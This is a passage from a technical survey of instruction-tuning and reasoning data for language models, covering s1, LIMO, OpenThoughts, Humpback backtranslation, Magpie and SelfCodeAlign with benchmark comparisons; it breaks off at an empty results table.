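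Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU hours instead of 7 and gained almost nothing over training on the chosen 1,000. On AIME24, where each problem is worth 3.3 points, the model trained on the full set solved only one more problem. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more, since the model trained on the random set solved four fewer problems than the one trained on the chosen set. The test is too short to measure these differences precisely, and the 95% confidence interval for the full set against the chosen one ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better.

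The savings also apply only to training, because s1 collected answers from its teacher, Gemini, to all 59,029 questions before choosing the 1,000.

The paper's best-known technique, which is separate from its data, is to add the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop reasoning, so that it continues. This raised the AIME24 score from 50.0 to 56.7, a gain of two problems. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that the increase in accuracy with thinking time came mostly from cutting the reasoning short at the low end, rather than from extending it.

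Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *LIMO* with 817 problems. They selected the problems from tens of millions and kept the best solutions written by people and by several models, including R1. The same Qwen2.5 student rose from 16.5 to 57.1 on AIME24 and from 79.4 to 94.8 on MATH500. When they trained it instead on 114,000 examples from an early OpenThoughts dataset, with solutions from R1, it reached only 50.2 and 80.6. The two teams' AIME24 scores are not directly comparable, because s1 reports 26.7 for the same untuned student.

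LIMO also shows how much the student model matters. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and design, on the same 817 examples, it scored only 10.0 on AIME24 and 60.4 on MATH500. They attribute the gap to the better mathematics and code in Qwen2.5's pretraining data. The two models may also differ in later tuning, but the result fits the idea that a small dataset mostly helps a model use what it has already learned.

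### When a million examples still help

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build reasoning data, and then made a dataset of 1.2 million examples. The teacher was QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The student kept improving well beyond the sizes that s1 and LIMO had used:

| Test | Before training | 100,000 examples | 1.2 million examples |
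|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 15.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 |
| AIME25 | 8.0 | 41.0 | 53.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming, 2023–24 problems) | 36.2 | 43.7 | 64.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| MATH500 | 70.8 | 89.0 | 90.0 |

Twelve times as much data added about 15 points on AIME24 and 21 on programming, but only one on MATH500. DeepSeek's model similarly beat s1's by 23 points on AIME24 but by only about one on MATH500. Whether a small dataset seems to be enough therefore depends partly on the test, because scores on an easy test soon have little room to improve.

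This is consistent with s1's finding that 59,000 examples were hardly better than 1,000. The 59,000 included many questions that the team had rejected as too easy or badly formatted, so their average quality was lower. In OpenThoughts, the smaller sets were samples of the full dataset, so average quality was about the same at every size.

A dataset can also grow without new questions. Guha and colleagues had the teacher answer each question 16 times, so their 1.2 million examples cover only about 75,000 questions. Using more sources of questions did not help. A student trained on programming questions from the two best sources averaged 41.3 across the tests, compared with 36.4 for one trained on 16 sources.

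In LIMA's experiments, by contrast, more varied examples gave better results, and the same was true in *Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024). *Only-IF* trained small models on a million examples of replacing one string of letters with another, and varied the number of replacement rules. Models that had seen fewer than 300 rules failed on new ones, while models that had seen more than 1,000 succeeded. These results differ from those of OpenThoughts partly because *Only-IF* tested models on instructions they had never seen, while OpenThoughts tested them in the same three fields as its training data. OpenThoughts also started with the best sources, so adding more meant adding worse ones.

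The teacher matters even when the dataset is small. Guha and colleagues compared students trained on the same 1,000 questions from s1 but on different teachers' reasoning. Replacing Gemini's reasoning with R1's left the AIME24 score at 56.7 but raised the AIME25 score from 26.7 to 60.0. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, the AIME24 score was only 40.0.

### How both results can hold

A small dataset can change how a model uses its abilities. Before training, Qwen2.5-32B could already solve 84% of MATH500, but it rarely reasoned at length or checked its own work. A thousand demonstrations are enough to make it do both regularly, and on many problems that is the only change it needs. Harder problems also require methods that the model uses unreliably or not at all, and it needs many more examples to learn those.

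Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned this idea into something they could measure. They argue that supporters and critics had talked past each other because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Their replacement is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with the model's help:

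C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's weights and P_θ a program P that can use those weights. The program's length includes any training examples, prompts or extra weights it contains, in compressed form, so a program that trains the model on a few examples is much shorter than one that trains it on a million. The hypothesis is then that, for many difficult tasks, a short program is enough if it can use a pretrained model.

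No one can compute the shortest length exactly, so the team built programs and used their lengths as upper limits. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following with three open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. On some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance. But getting the best results from a model that had only been pretrained typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Post-trained models reached the same level with programs several orders of magnitude shorter.

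So the hypothesis holds in a weaker form than LIMA's. A little information can produce much of the improvement, but the last part can take far more. s1 and LIMO both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which its developer had already tuned extensively, so part of what their small datasets drew out may have come from that tuning rather than from pretraining. The measure leaves out the work of finding a short program, so it would count s1's 1,000 examples but not the 58,000 others that Gemini answered.

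It is harder to tell whether large datasets add new ability or just draw out more of what the model already had. After training on 100,000 OpenThoughts examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score rose from 43.2 to 83.8 on MATH500 and from 4.7 to 37.0 on AIME24. The AIME24 gain suggests new ability, but the model may already have known the necessary mathematics without being able to combine it over a long solution, and a test score cannot distinguish the two.

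### How far reasoning data overturned The False Promise

Reasoning distillation clearly refuted the broad claim that imitating a stronger model improves style but not problem solving. The OpenThoughts student learned only by imitation, and its AIME25 score rose from 8.0 to 53.3. Every AIME answer is a whole number, so a confident tone can't raise the score. The team also left AIME25 out of the experiments they used to design the dataset, so they did not tune their method to it.

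Several things had changed since 2023. The new data concentrated on mathematics, programming and science, and it included the teacher's working, whereas most of the ChatGPT data had only finished answers. There were also far more examples. Even at 1,000 tokens each, a low estimate for long reasoning, 1.2 million examples would total eight times the 150 million tokens in the earlier study. The students had much better pretraining too. Gudibande and colleagues had found that narrow imitation worked, and had named better base models and huge datasets as ways to close the gap. The later results therefore conflict more with their pessimism about imitation than with their measurements.

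Their finding about factual knowledge has held up better. The OpenThoughts student's score on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts in many subjects, fell from 12.7 before training to 10.2 after. Its GPQA score more than doubled, but those questions require reasoning as well as knowledge. None of s1, LIMO and OpenThoughts included a test of short factual questions like the one on which the ChatGPT imitators got worse.

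## Humpback: web text with self-written instructions and self-given grades

Many passages on the web would make good answers to the right question. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model write the missing questions. The term "backtranslation" comes from machine translation, where a model translates human-written sentences back into the source language to create training pairs. The resulting model, Meta's Humpback, ranked first on a public leaderboard among LLaMA models trained without help from a stronger model, but it clearly lost to a model of the same size trained on a teacher's conversations.

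### How the model labels web text

The method has five steps:

1. The team took 3,200 seed examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. They used only English answers that human raters had ranked best.
2. They drew 502,133 passages from ClueWeb, a corpus of popular web pages. Each passage was the text under one heading and had 600 to 3,000 characters.
3. As in *David against Goliath*, they trained LLaMA on the seed examples in reverse, to predict the instruction from the answer. This backward model then wrote an instruction for every passage.
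4. They trained another copy of LLaMA on the seed examples in the normal direction and prompted it to grade each pair from 1 to 5. A 5 meant a perfect answer from an AI assistant, and a 1 covered passages that were vague, off-topic or promotional.
5. They trained LLaMA on the seed examples plus the best-graded pairs, and used this better model to grade all the pairs again. The 41,821 pairs that it graded highest, together with the seed examples, trained the final model.

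For example, the backward model wrote the instruction "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era" for a passage about Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts.

People wrote the answers in this dataset, and the model wrote only the instructions and grades. Humpback therefore learned to produce human-written answers, whereas GPT-3 in Self-Instruct learned from its own. A bad instruction can pair a passage with the wrong question but cannot add false statements to the passage.

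Web passages still do not read like an assistant's replies, so the team added a sentence to each training prompt. For seed examples, they asked for an answer in an assistant's style, and for web examples, they asked for an answer with knowledge from web search. A model trained this way and tested with both sentences in the prompt had a win rate of 66.5%, compared with 60.0% for a model trained and tested without them.

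### Graded and ungraded data

To test whether the grades mattered, Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on growing samples of the ungraded pairs, of the 195,043 pairs graded 4 or higher, and of the 41,821 graded 4.5 or higher. GPT-4 compared the resulting models' answers with those of text-davinci-003. Adding ungraded data did not improve the win rate, but adding more of the best-graded data did. LIMA's team had seen no clear gain from adding more filtered examples, so that result does not hold for every source of good data.

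The grader was not very accurate. One of the researchers labelled 250 pairs by hand and judged 20% of them good. The table compares the graders from the two rounds with GPT-4. The win rates are for LLaMA-7B after training on 100 pairs that each grader selected, and have a standard error of about 3 points.

| Grader | Selected pairs that were good | Good pairs that it selected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
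| First round | 44% | 9% | 35.7 |
| Second round | 52% | 44% | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% | 41.0 |

Almost half of the pairs the second-round grader selected were bad, but raising the share of good pairs from 20% to about 50% was enough to make unhelpful data useful. The grader seems to have removed many overlong instructions, since the average length fell from 352 characters in the full set to 115 in the final selection.

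Training on the graded web text and the human-written seed examples together worked much better than training on the seed examples alone. The web text alone did no better than the seed examples. Li and colleagues suggest that the seed examples match the style of an assistant, while the web text adds a wider range of subjects and tasks.

### What ten times as much data buys

Li and colleagues also measured how quickly different datasets improve a model as they grow. They trained LLaMA-7B on samples of 100 to 51,200 examples and fitted the results to

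w = α log N + C

where w is the win rate in per cent, N is the number of examples and C is a constant. The slope α is the number of points gained each time log N rises by 1.

| Dataset | Who wrote the answers | α | Growth in data that adds as much as ten times more Humpback data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback | People | 6.95 | 10-fold |
| WizardLLM | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 5.69 | 17-fold |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | GPT-4 | 5.40 | 19-fold |
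| Vicuna | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 4.53 | 34-fold |
| Open Assistant | People | 4.43 | 37-fold |
| LIMA | People | 2.86 | 270-fold |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 1.99 | 3,100-fold |

The last column is 10 raised to the power 6.95/α, whatever the base of the logarithm. The number of points gained depends on the base, which Li and colleagues do not state. If the base is 10, going from 4,000 to 40,000 Humpback examples adds 6.95 points. If the logarithm is natural, it adds 6.95 × 2.303, or 16 points.

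A later experiment suggests that the logarithm's base is 10. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, trained Llama-2-7B on Humpback-style data from ClueWeb, always adding the 3,200 seed examples. Increasing the web examples from 3,200 to 12,800 raised the win rate from 68.0 to 70.8, a gain of 2.7 points before rounding. With the seed examples included, the training data grew 2.5-fold, and for that increase the formula predicts a gain of 2.8 points in base 10 and 6.4 with the natural logarithm. This is only a rough check because the base model was different, but it suggests that ten times as much Humpback data raises the win rate by about 7 points.

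The slopes are also less precise than they look in the table. LIMA has only 1,000 examples, so its slope comes from very small training sets. Humpback's slope comes from a mixture of web text and the Open Assistant seed examples rather than web text alone.

The win rate depends on C as well as the slope, so a dataset with a steeper slope can still have a lower win rate. Suppose one dataset gives a win rate of 50% at 1,000 examples and gains 7 points with every tenfold increase, while another starts at 60% and gains 2. At 10,000 examples the first is still behind, at 57% against 62%, and it only catches up at 100,000. The line also cannot continue indefinitely, because a win rate cannot exceed 100%.

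### Win rates at equal model size

The finished models' win rates against text-davinci-003, again with GPT-4 as the judge, look less favourable to Humpback than the slopes:

| Model | Training examples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLLM 13B | 190,000 | 86.32 |
| Humpback 33B | 45,000 | 79.84 |
| Vicuna 33B | 140,000 | 88.99 |
| LIMA 65B | 1,000 | 62.70 |
| Humpback 65B | 45,000 | 83.71 |
| Humpback 70B (Llama 2) | 45,000 | 87.94 |

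Humpback 70B came within about a point of Vicuna 33B, but Humpback was twice the size and used a newer base model. When both models were 33B, Vicuna led by 9 points. WizardLLM also beat Humpback 65B at a fifth of the size.

Vicuna had three times as many examples, but that probably does not explain the whole gap. At the slope from the 7B experiments, tripling Humpback's data would add 3.4 points to its win rate if the fit uses base-10 logarithms, or 7.9 if it uses natural logarithms.

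Nguyen and colleagues compared the datasets more evenly by training the same Llama 2 base models on almost equal amounts of each. They added the same seed examples to every dataset, which may have narrowed the differences. ShareGPT contains users' conversations with ChatGPT, Open Orca contains GPT-4's answers to existing language tasks, and Evol-Instruct contains the kind of data used to train WizardLLM.

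| Training data | Llama-2-7B, 12,800 examples | Llama-2-70B, 51,200 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 70.8 | 88.2 (41,800 examples) |
| ShareGPT | 72.7 | 88.6 |
| Open Orca | 74.2 | 87.3 |
| Evol-Instruct | 72.3 | 86.1 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 71.2 | 86.2 |
| Self-Instruct | 65.1 | 78.5 |

With the 7B student, all four sets of data from ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better than Humpback's. With the 70B student, Humpback's data did better than all of them except ShareGPT. Length-controlled scores with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge put it ahead of only Evol-Instruct, but with Claude 3 Opus as the judge it was again behind only ShareGPT. Humpback's data can therefore come close to a teacher's on a large student when the number of examples is equal, but the advantage its steep slope suggested did not appear with the smaller student.

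Humpback also improved on some tests with known answers. The 65B model scored 59.0 on MMLU without worked examples in the prompt, up from 54.8 for untuned LLaMA. But untuned LLaMA scored 63.4 when the prompt included five worked examples, so the tuning may mostly have helped the model use knowledge it already had. Li and colleagues' examples of improved mathematical reasoning include a question about the average speed of a runner who covers 6 miles in 45 minutes. The seed model answered 4 miles per hour and the improved model 13.33, but the correct answer is 8.

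### Rewriting the web text

Most later versions of backtranslation changed the answers, which in Humpback were human-written web text. Nguyen and colleagues took passages from Dolma, a free web corpus, and had Llama-2-70B-chat rewrite each one as a reply to its generated instruction. This raised the 70B student's win rate from 87.4 to 91.7, higher than with any dataset in the table above. Rewriting helped more than filtering, since rewritten passages still gave 90.5 without the filter.

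The web text also helped with facts. When asked about the Chicago Symphony Orchestra's first tour of Russia, the chat model answered from memory that it took place in 1971 and produced a Grammy-winning recording. The web passage gave the date as 1990, and the rewritten answer kept that date. Students trained on rewritten answers had a win rate of 90.2, against 87.6 for those trained on the chat model's own answers to the same instructions.

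Much of this improvement disappeared on a stricter test, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Students trained on filtered data scored 16.7 with or without rewriting, and those trained on rewritten answers scored 17.9, against 17.8 for those trained on the chat model's own answers. Rewriting also makes Humpback less independent of other models. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the chat model with Llama 2 tuned only on the seed examples, the rewritten data produced a weaker student.

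Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, had a model write every answer. In two thirds of their examples, the instruction is a web page with a request to rewrite it. In the rest, Llama-3-70B-Instruct writes a question that the page would answer, answers it, and then corrects its answer using the page. Llama-3-8B averaged 28.2 on four instruction-following benchmarks after training on 100,000 of these examples, and 13.7 after training on 100,000 backtranslated ones from the same web pages. This may not be a fair comparison with Humpback, because Jiang and colleagues describe no grading step for the backtranslated set, and Humpback's data did not help without grading.

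For long texts, *Suri* (2024) kept the human writing but used a teacher model, GPT-4-turbo, to write the instructions. Each instruction had a main goal and about ten detailed constraints.

### Backtranslation without seeds, and at larger scale

The 3,200 human examples may not be necessary. In *CYCLE-INSTRUCT*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model tidy raw text into questions and answers, then trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the result. The first copy answers the real questions, and the second learns to recover each question from the first copy's answer. The second copy then writes questions for the real answers, and the first learns to recover those answers. Each copy therefore learns to produce text from the corpus, using prompts written by the other copy.

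On text from wikiHow, this method averaged 51.1 across four knowledge and reasoning tests, compared with 49.6 for the best version of backtranslation with seeds and 51.0 for training on labels from GPT-4o mini. The model's own labels thus matched a teacher's on web text. On Dolly, a human-written dataset with more varied tasks, the model's own labels averaged 51.1, below the 53.5 for the original answers.

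Self-grading has also worked on reasoning questions. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalReasoning*, used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to write 2.8 million questions from web documents. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered about 15,000 of them 32 times each and graded its own answers. Training then made its best-graded answers more likely than its worst. This raised its average score on two science and knowledge tests from 40.8 to 43.7, compared with 43.1 when a separate 70B reward model graded the answers. The much larger grader brought no visible benefit, though the 0.6-point difference is too small to show that self-grading is better.

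The same backward approach can supply missing reasoning as well as missing questions. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) starts from 16,000 questions and good answers found on the web, and searches for a plan that makes each known answer more probable. The writing model DeepWriter-8B was trained on the resulting dataset.

In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) applied the idea to pretraining. They turned about 18 million real user queries into templates, matched them to web documents, and produced more than a billion instructions with answers. At least 80% of each answer came directly from the document, and a small judge model kept only pairs it graded 4 or 5 out of 5. A 1.8B model pretrained on 300 billion tokens of this data scored 33.0 on MixEval, a mixture of knowledge and reasoning questions, compared with 24.0 for one pretrained on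 the original documents. Grading improved results overall at this scale too. As in Humpback, people wrote most of the text in the answers, but the small models that assembled the pairs had learned the task from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

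## Magpie: data taken from an open chat model

In Magpie (Xu et al., 2024), an open chat model writes both the questions and the answers, so the method needs no seed examples and, unlike backtranslation, no existing text to supply the answers.

### How a chat model writes the user's question

A chat model reads a conversation as one continuous text, in which special markers show whose turn it is. Its input has the form

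x = T_pre ⊕ q ⊕ T_post

where q is the user's question, T_pre and T_post are the fixed pieces of template before and after it, and ⊕ joins texts end to end. In Llama 3, T_pre consists of a marker that opens a header, the word "user" and a marker that closes the header. T_post consists of a marker that ends the user's turn and a similar header with the word "assistant".

Magpie uses this template in two steps:

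1. A program gives the model T_pre and nothing else. The model predicts the next token as usual, and because its developer tuned it on conversations in this format, it continues with something a user might ask.
2. The program puts that question into the full template, and the model answers it.

Because the model samples the question at random, repeating the first step gives a different question each time. For example, Llama-3-70B-Instruct produced a request for birthday ideas and a puzzle about three unlabelled light switches. More random sampling made the questions harder and more varied but slightly lowered their quality.

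The method works even with models whose developers left the users' turns out of the training loss, so that tuning never directly trained the models to predict a question. Xu and colleagues suggest that such models still retain some memory of the questions in their tuning data, but they did not test this.

A system prompt, a general instruction placed before the conversation, can steer the questions towards mathematics, programming or another language. Adding T_pre again after an answer produces a follow-up question, although the 8B model sometimes failed to stay in the user's role.

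The team made 3 million examples with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 206 GPU hours and 1 million with Llama-3-70B-Instruct in 614 GPU hours. Over half the questions in the 70B model's set are requests for information. A safety classifier flagged less than 1% of each dataset.

### What the filters did

The team then selected 300,000 examples from each dataset. Llama-3-8B-Instruct graded the questions, and a separate reward model scored the answers. In the table, r is the reward model's score for an answer, and r_base is its score for the untuned base model's answer to the same question.

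| Condition | 8B model's data | 70B model's data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the question | Good or better | Average or better |
| Difficulty | Medium or harder | Any |
| Duplicate questions | Removed | Removed |
| Score of the answer | r − r_base > 0 | r > −12 |
| Final selection | The 300,000 longest answers | The 300,000 longest answers |

Filtering hardly changed the results with the 8B model's data. With the 70B model's data, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 21.7 to 25.1 and the raw win rate from 22.2 to 29.5. Choosing long answers probably explains much of the gain in raw win rate. A filter with stricter grading and no selection by length reached almost the same length-controlled win rate, 24.9, but a raw win rate of only 25.1.

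### Chat scores on the same base model

Xu and colleagues compared Magpie with other public datasets by training the Llama-3-8B base model on each. The win rates below are length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training data | Author of the answers | Examples | Win rate | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100,000 | 7.21 | 4.0 | not reported |
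| UltraChat | ChatGPT | 208,000 | 8.29 | 3.6 | 50.57 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | Several sources | 1 million | 12.89 | 8.2 | 67.02 |
| WildChat | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 652,000 | 14.62 | 8.7 | 48.75 |
| Magpie, filtered | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 300,000 | 22.66 | 14.9 | 52.24 |
| Magpie, filtered | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 300,000 | 25.08 | 18.9 | 47.92 |
| Meta's official chat model | | over 10 million | 22.92 | 20.6 | 71.72 |

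Both Magpie sets produced much better chat scores than the other public datasets. The win rates have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the student trained on the 8B model's data effectively tied with the official model. On Arena-Hard, the official model scored higher than both students.

The larger generator's advantage is doubtful because the two filtered sets went through different filters, and the unfiltered sets of 300,000 examples gave almost equal win rates, 22.0 with the 8B model's data and 21.7 with the 70B model's.

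The data also worked for base models from another family, Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen1.5-4B scored 9.1 after training on the 70B model's filtered set, compared with 5.9 for its official chat version. Qwen1.5-7B scored 15.1, compared with 14.8 for its official version, but the smaller Qwen2-1.5B scored 3.5, below its official version's 3.9.

Preference tuning raised the scores much further. It trains the model on pairs of answers to the same question, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The generator answered each of 100,000 Magpie questions five times, and a reward model picked the best and worst of the five. The student's win rate rose from 22.7 to 45.5 with the 8B model's answers and from 25.1 to 50.1 with the 70B model's. Since 45.5 is about twice the 8B generator's own score, much of the extra improvement probably came from the reward model's judgments.

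### Weaker mathematics

The ranking on GSM8K was very different. The student trained on OpenHermes 2.5 beat the two Magpie students by 15 and 19 points, and the official model scored higher still. On MMLU, the Magpie students scored 64.5 and 64.3, lower than the students trained on any other public dataset except GenQA.

Xu and colleagues attributed the weak mathematics results to a shortage of reasoning questions, so they used system prompts to generate another 150,000 examples on mathematics, programming and reasoning. Adding these to the 70B model's filtered set raised the GSM8K score from 47.9 to 63.1, which closed nearly two thirds of the gap to the official model. This suggests that the original questions were a large part of the problem.

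*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an outside evaluation, found an even sharper contrast. It compared several 8B models, including one it calls Magpie 8B. Magpie 8B's length-controlled win rate was 49.0, about twice the 24.2 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But it scored 5.1 on the MATH benchmark, compared with Llama's 42.5, and 38.8 on IFEval, compared with Llama's 80.6. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. Some of the difference may not reflect ability, since *Tülu 3* attributes many of the lowest scores in the comparison to badly formatted or repetitive answers.

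### Whether the chat model is a hidden teacher

There is a good case that Magpie works without a teacher. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct generates data for Llama-3-8B, the two models have the same size and pretraining, so the generator has no advantage from either. Meta's tuning may also have mostly changed the form of the model's responses, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict.

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) offers some support for this. It trained OLMo-7B, an open base model, on answers without their instructions. This model won 43.7% of comparisons with a normally tuned version, whereas the untuned base model won 4.7%. The base model could apparently already match answers to questions, and mainly needed to learn what a good answer looks like. If so, a chat model's data may teach its own base model little it does not already know.

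One objection is that Magpie transfers the results of Meta's private tuning data to a new model. Meta had tuned the generator on ten million examples, then improved it further with preference tuning. Magpie depends on that tuning, which taught the model both to continue a user's turn with a question and to answer it well. The team always chose the most probable token when generating answers, because they thought it was more likely to come from the model's training data. The student trained on this data had a chat score almost equal to the generator's.

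The experiment with Qwen3-4B also suggests that a tuned model can be a real teacher for a base model of the same size. The base model learned much more from the tuned model's answers than from its own. The experiment used reasoning tests, on which better style alone should help less than in chat.

But using a tuned model to generate the data is not enough to produce a strong student. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also generated the Self-Instruct data, and the student trained on that data was much weaker, so Magpie's success must be partly due to its more varied questions.

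Models that have never learned from another model are becoming harder to find. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all their training data. The base models' training includes a 100-billion-token stage with instruction data and written-out reasoning, added to prepare them for later tuning. A base model like this has already learned from AI-written text before it generates any data of its own. Chat models can also learn abilities from larger ones. Ettinger and colleagues think their 7B reasoning model trails the Qwen 3 models on knowledge tests mainly because Alibaba distilled those models from its largest one.

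Magpie removes the need for a larger or proprietary teacher if a developer can download a good chat model. It is much weaker evidence that a model can improve by itself, because the student trained with supervised fine-tuning only caught up with a version of the same model that Meta had already tuned.

### Questions from real users

Magpie's success raised the question of whether developers still needed human-written instructions. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, using about 454,000 opening messages from real chatbot conversations. They discarded the original answers and had two open models, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-IT, write new ones.

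In two of the tests, the same model answered the users' questions and Magpie's, and both sets had the same number of examples. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

| Author of the answers | Examples | Magpie's questions | Users' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B-IT | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

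The users' questions gave better results in both tests, and the lead was several times the variation between repeated runs. Selection may explain part of the lead, particularly in the first test. Ma and colleagues took the 49,052 best-graded examples from their dataset of about 453,000, whereas the Magpie dataset had only 49,052 in total.

With the full datasets, training on users' questions and the 405B model's answers gave higher scores than training on the strongest Magpie set for three of four base models. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, which scored 6.49 with the users' questions and 6.85 with Magpie's. Only the Magpie set included conversations with follow-up questions. On the first turn alone, OLMo-2-13B scored 7.50 with the users' questions and 7.16 with Magpie's.

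The new answers mattered even more than the questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.82 when trained on the 405B model's answers and 4.15 when trained on the best of the original answers, which dated from mid-2023 and came from 25 models, including versions of GPT and Claude. A recent open model can therefore be a better source than older proprietary ones, which probably also helps explain Magpie's lead over UltraChat. These results are all chat scores, so they do not show whether users' questions would have fixed Magpie's weakness in mathematics.

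### Open-model data in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

Tülu 3, a set of chat models that the Allen Institute built on Llama 3.1, still relied mostly on people and proprietary models for its instruction-tuning data. Lambert and colleagues collected 939,344 examples, generally keeping existing answers if people or leading models had written them, and had GPT-4o write most of the new ones. Real users' questions helped here too, since removing the WildChat examples lowered the 8B model's length-controlled win rate after instruction tuning from 12.4 to 7.5.

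Open models had a larger role in preference tuning. For each prompt, the team drew four models at random from a pool of open and proprietary ones, and GPT-4o graded their answers. They also included answers from Tülu 3 itself, which gave better average results than using only other models' answers. An open model could probably have done the grading too. In a test on 10,000 prompts, students trained on GPT-4o's grades averaged 57.3, and those trained on Llama 3.1 405B's grades averaged 57.2.

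Even weak open models can supply useful preference pairs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) replaced Tülu 3's pairs with simpler ones, in which a small open model wrote the preferred answer and a weaker model wrote the rejected one. When Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct wrote the preferred answers, the 8B Tülu model averaged 0.4 points more than with the original data. Preferred answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct raised the 8B model's GSM8K score by 5.5 points, even though Llama was worse at GSM8K than the student. The student seems to learn from the difference between the two answers, so neither has to be better than what the student could write.

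Olmo 3, released in late 2025, uses open-model data much more heavily, especially in the version that reasons before answering. That version's instruction-tuning set has about 2.3 million examples, and the newly generated reasoning and answers come from the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Both were already strong reasoners, so this is still training with a teacher. GPT-4.1 wrote tests for some of the programs in the set, but not the programs themselves. The version that answers directly still uses data from proprietary models. Ettinger and colleagues replaced its old GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with new ones from GPT-4.1, and used several OpenAI models to generate examples of tool use.

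After the reasoning model's instruction tuning, further training on answers from Qwen3-32B made it worse. The team made Qwen3-32B's answers useful again by pairing them with worse ones from Qwen3-0.6B. Preference tuning on 200,000 such pairs raised the 32B reasoning model's score from 66.2 to 70.7 on AIME25 and from 75.8 to 81.9 on LiveCodeBench, though its IFEval score fell from 83.9 to 80.6.

For the version that answers directly, the team also tried pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which a GPT judge chose from the answers of many models. At first these pairs did not help, probably because most of the models were so good that the two answers were too similar. The pairs helped once the team included answers from weaker models in every set and always used the worst answer as the rejected one.

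## SelfCodeAlign: a code model's own tested answers against GPT-4o's

A computer can check a program by running it, so a model that writes code can filter its own answers more reliably than one that writes chat replies. In *SelfCodeAlign*, Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024) trained base models on their own answers, filtered this way. One of them, Alibaba's CodeQwen1.5-7B, solved only two more test problems when trained on its own answers than when trained on GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's answers had not gone through the same check.

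### From a Python function to a tested answer

The pipeline has five steps:

1. The team extracted 5.4 million documented Python functions from The Stack, a collection of openly licensed code, and kept about 249,000. They removed functions that failed an automatic type check, returned no value, had poor documentation, nearly duplicated others or overlapped with the test benchmarks.
2. The base model reads a function and lists the programming concepts in it.
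3. The model writes a new task from those concepts, with a randomly chosen difficulty and type (a function, a class or a whole program).
4. It writes several answers to the task, each with its own tests.
5. A program runs every answer against its tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm. It discards the failures and keeps one passing answer at random.

For example, the model read a function that extracts the domain of an email address and listed concepts such as "URL manipulation". It then wrote a task asking for a class that also splits web addresses into their parts. The team supplied 21 worked examples to show the base model what to write. No chat model takes part, so the data cannot pass on a developer's private instruction tuning, as Magpie's can, unless the developer mixed such data into pretraining.

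The main test was HumanEval+, which has 164 problems that each require a short Python function, with about 80 times as many test cases as the original HumanEval. Listing concepts before writing tasks improved the score: in an experiment with 37,000 of the functions, CodeQwen scored 65.2 with the full pipeline and 59.8 when it wrote tasks directly from the functions.

An earlier version of the pipeline produced StarCoder2-Instruct, a 15B model tuned entirely on its own output. The model card, BigCode's *starcoder2-15b-instruct-v0.1*, lists about 500,000 executed answers, which the team cut to 50,000 by removing duplicates. The model scored 72.6 on HumanEval, just above the 72.0 of CodeLlama-70B-Instruct, which is more than four times its size. On the stricter HumanEval+, it scored 63.4 and CodeLlama-70B-Instruct scored 65.2. According to the card, the model may ignore instructions about output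 format and may do worse in languages other than Python.

### A two-problem lead over GPT-4o

To compare the pipeline with distillation, Wei and colleagues trained CodeQwen1.5-7B on four datasets of 74,000 examples each. Two datasets contained CodeQwen's and GPT-4o's answers to the same tasks, while the two GPT-3.5 datasets had their own tasks.

| Training data | Author of the answers | HumanEval+ pass@1 | Problems solved |
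|---|---|---|---|
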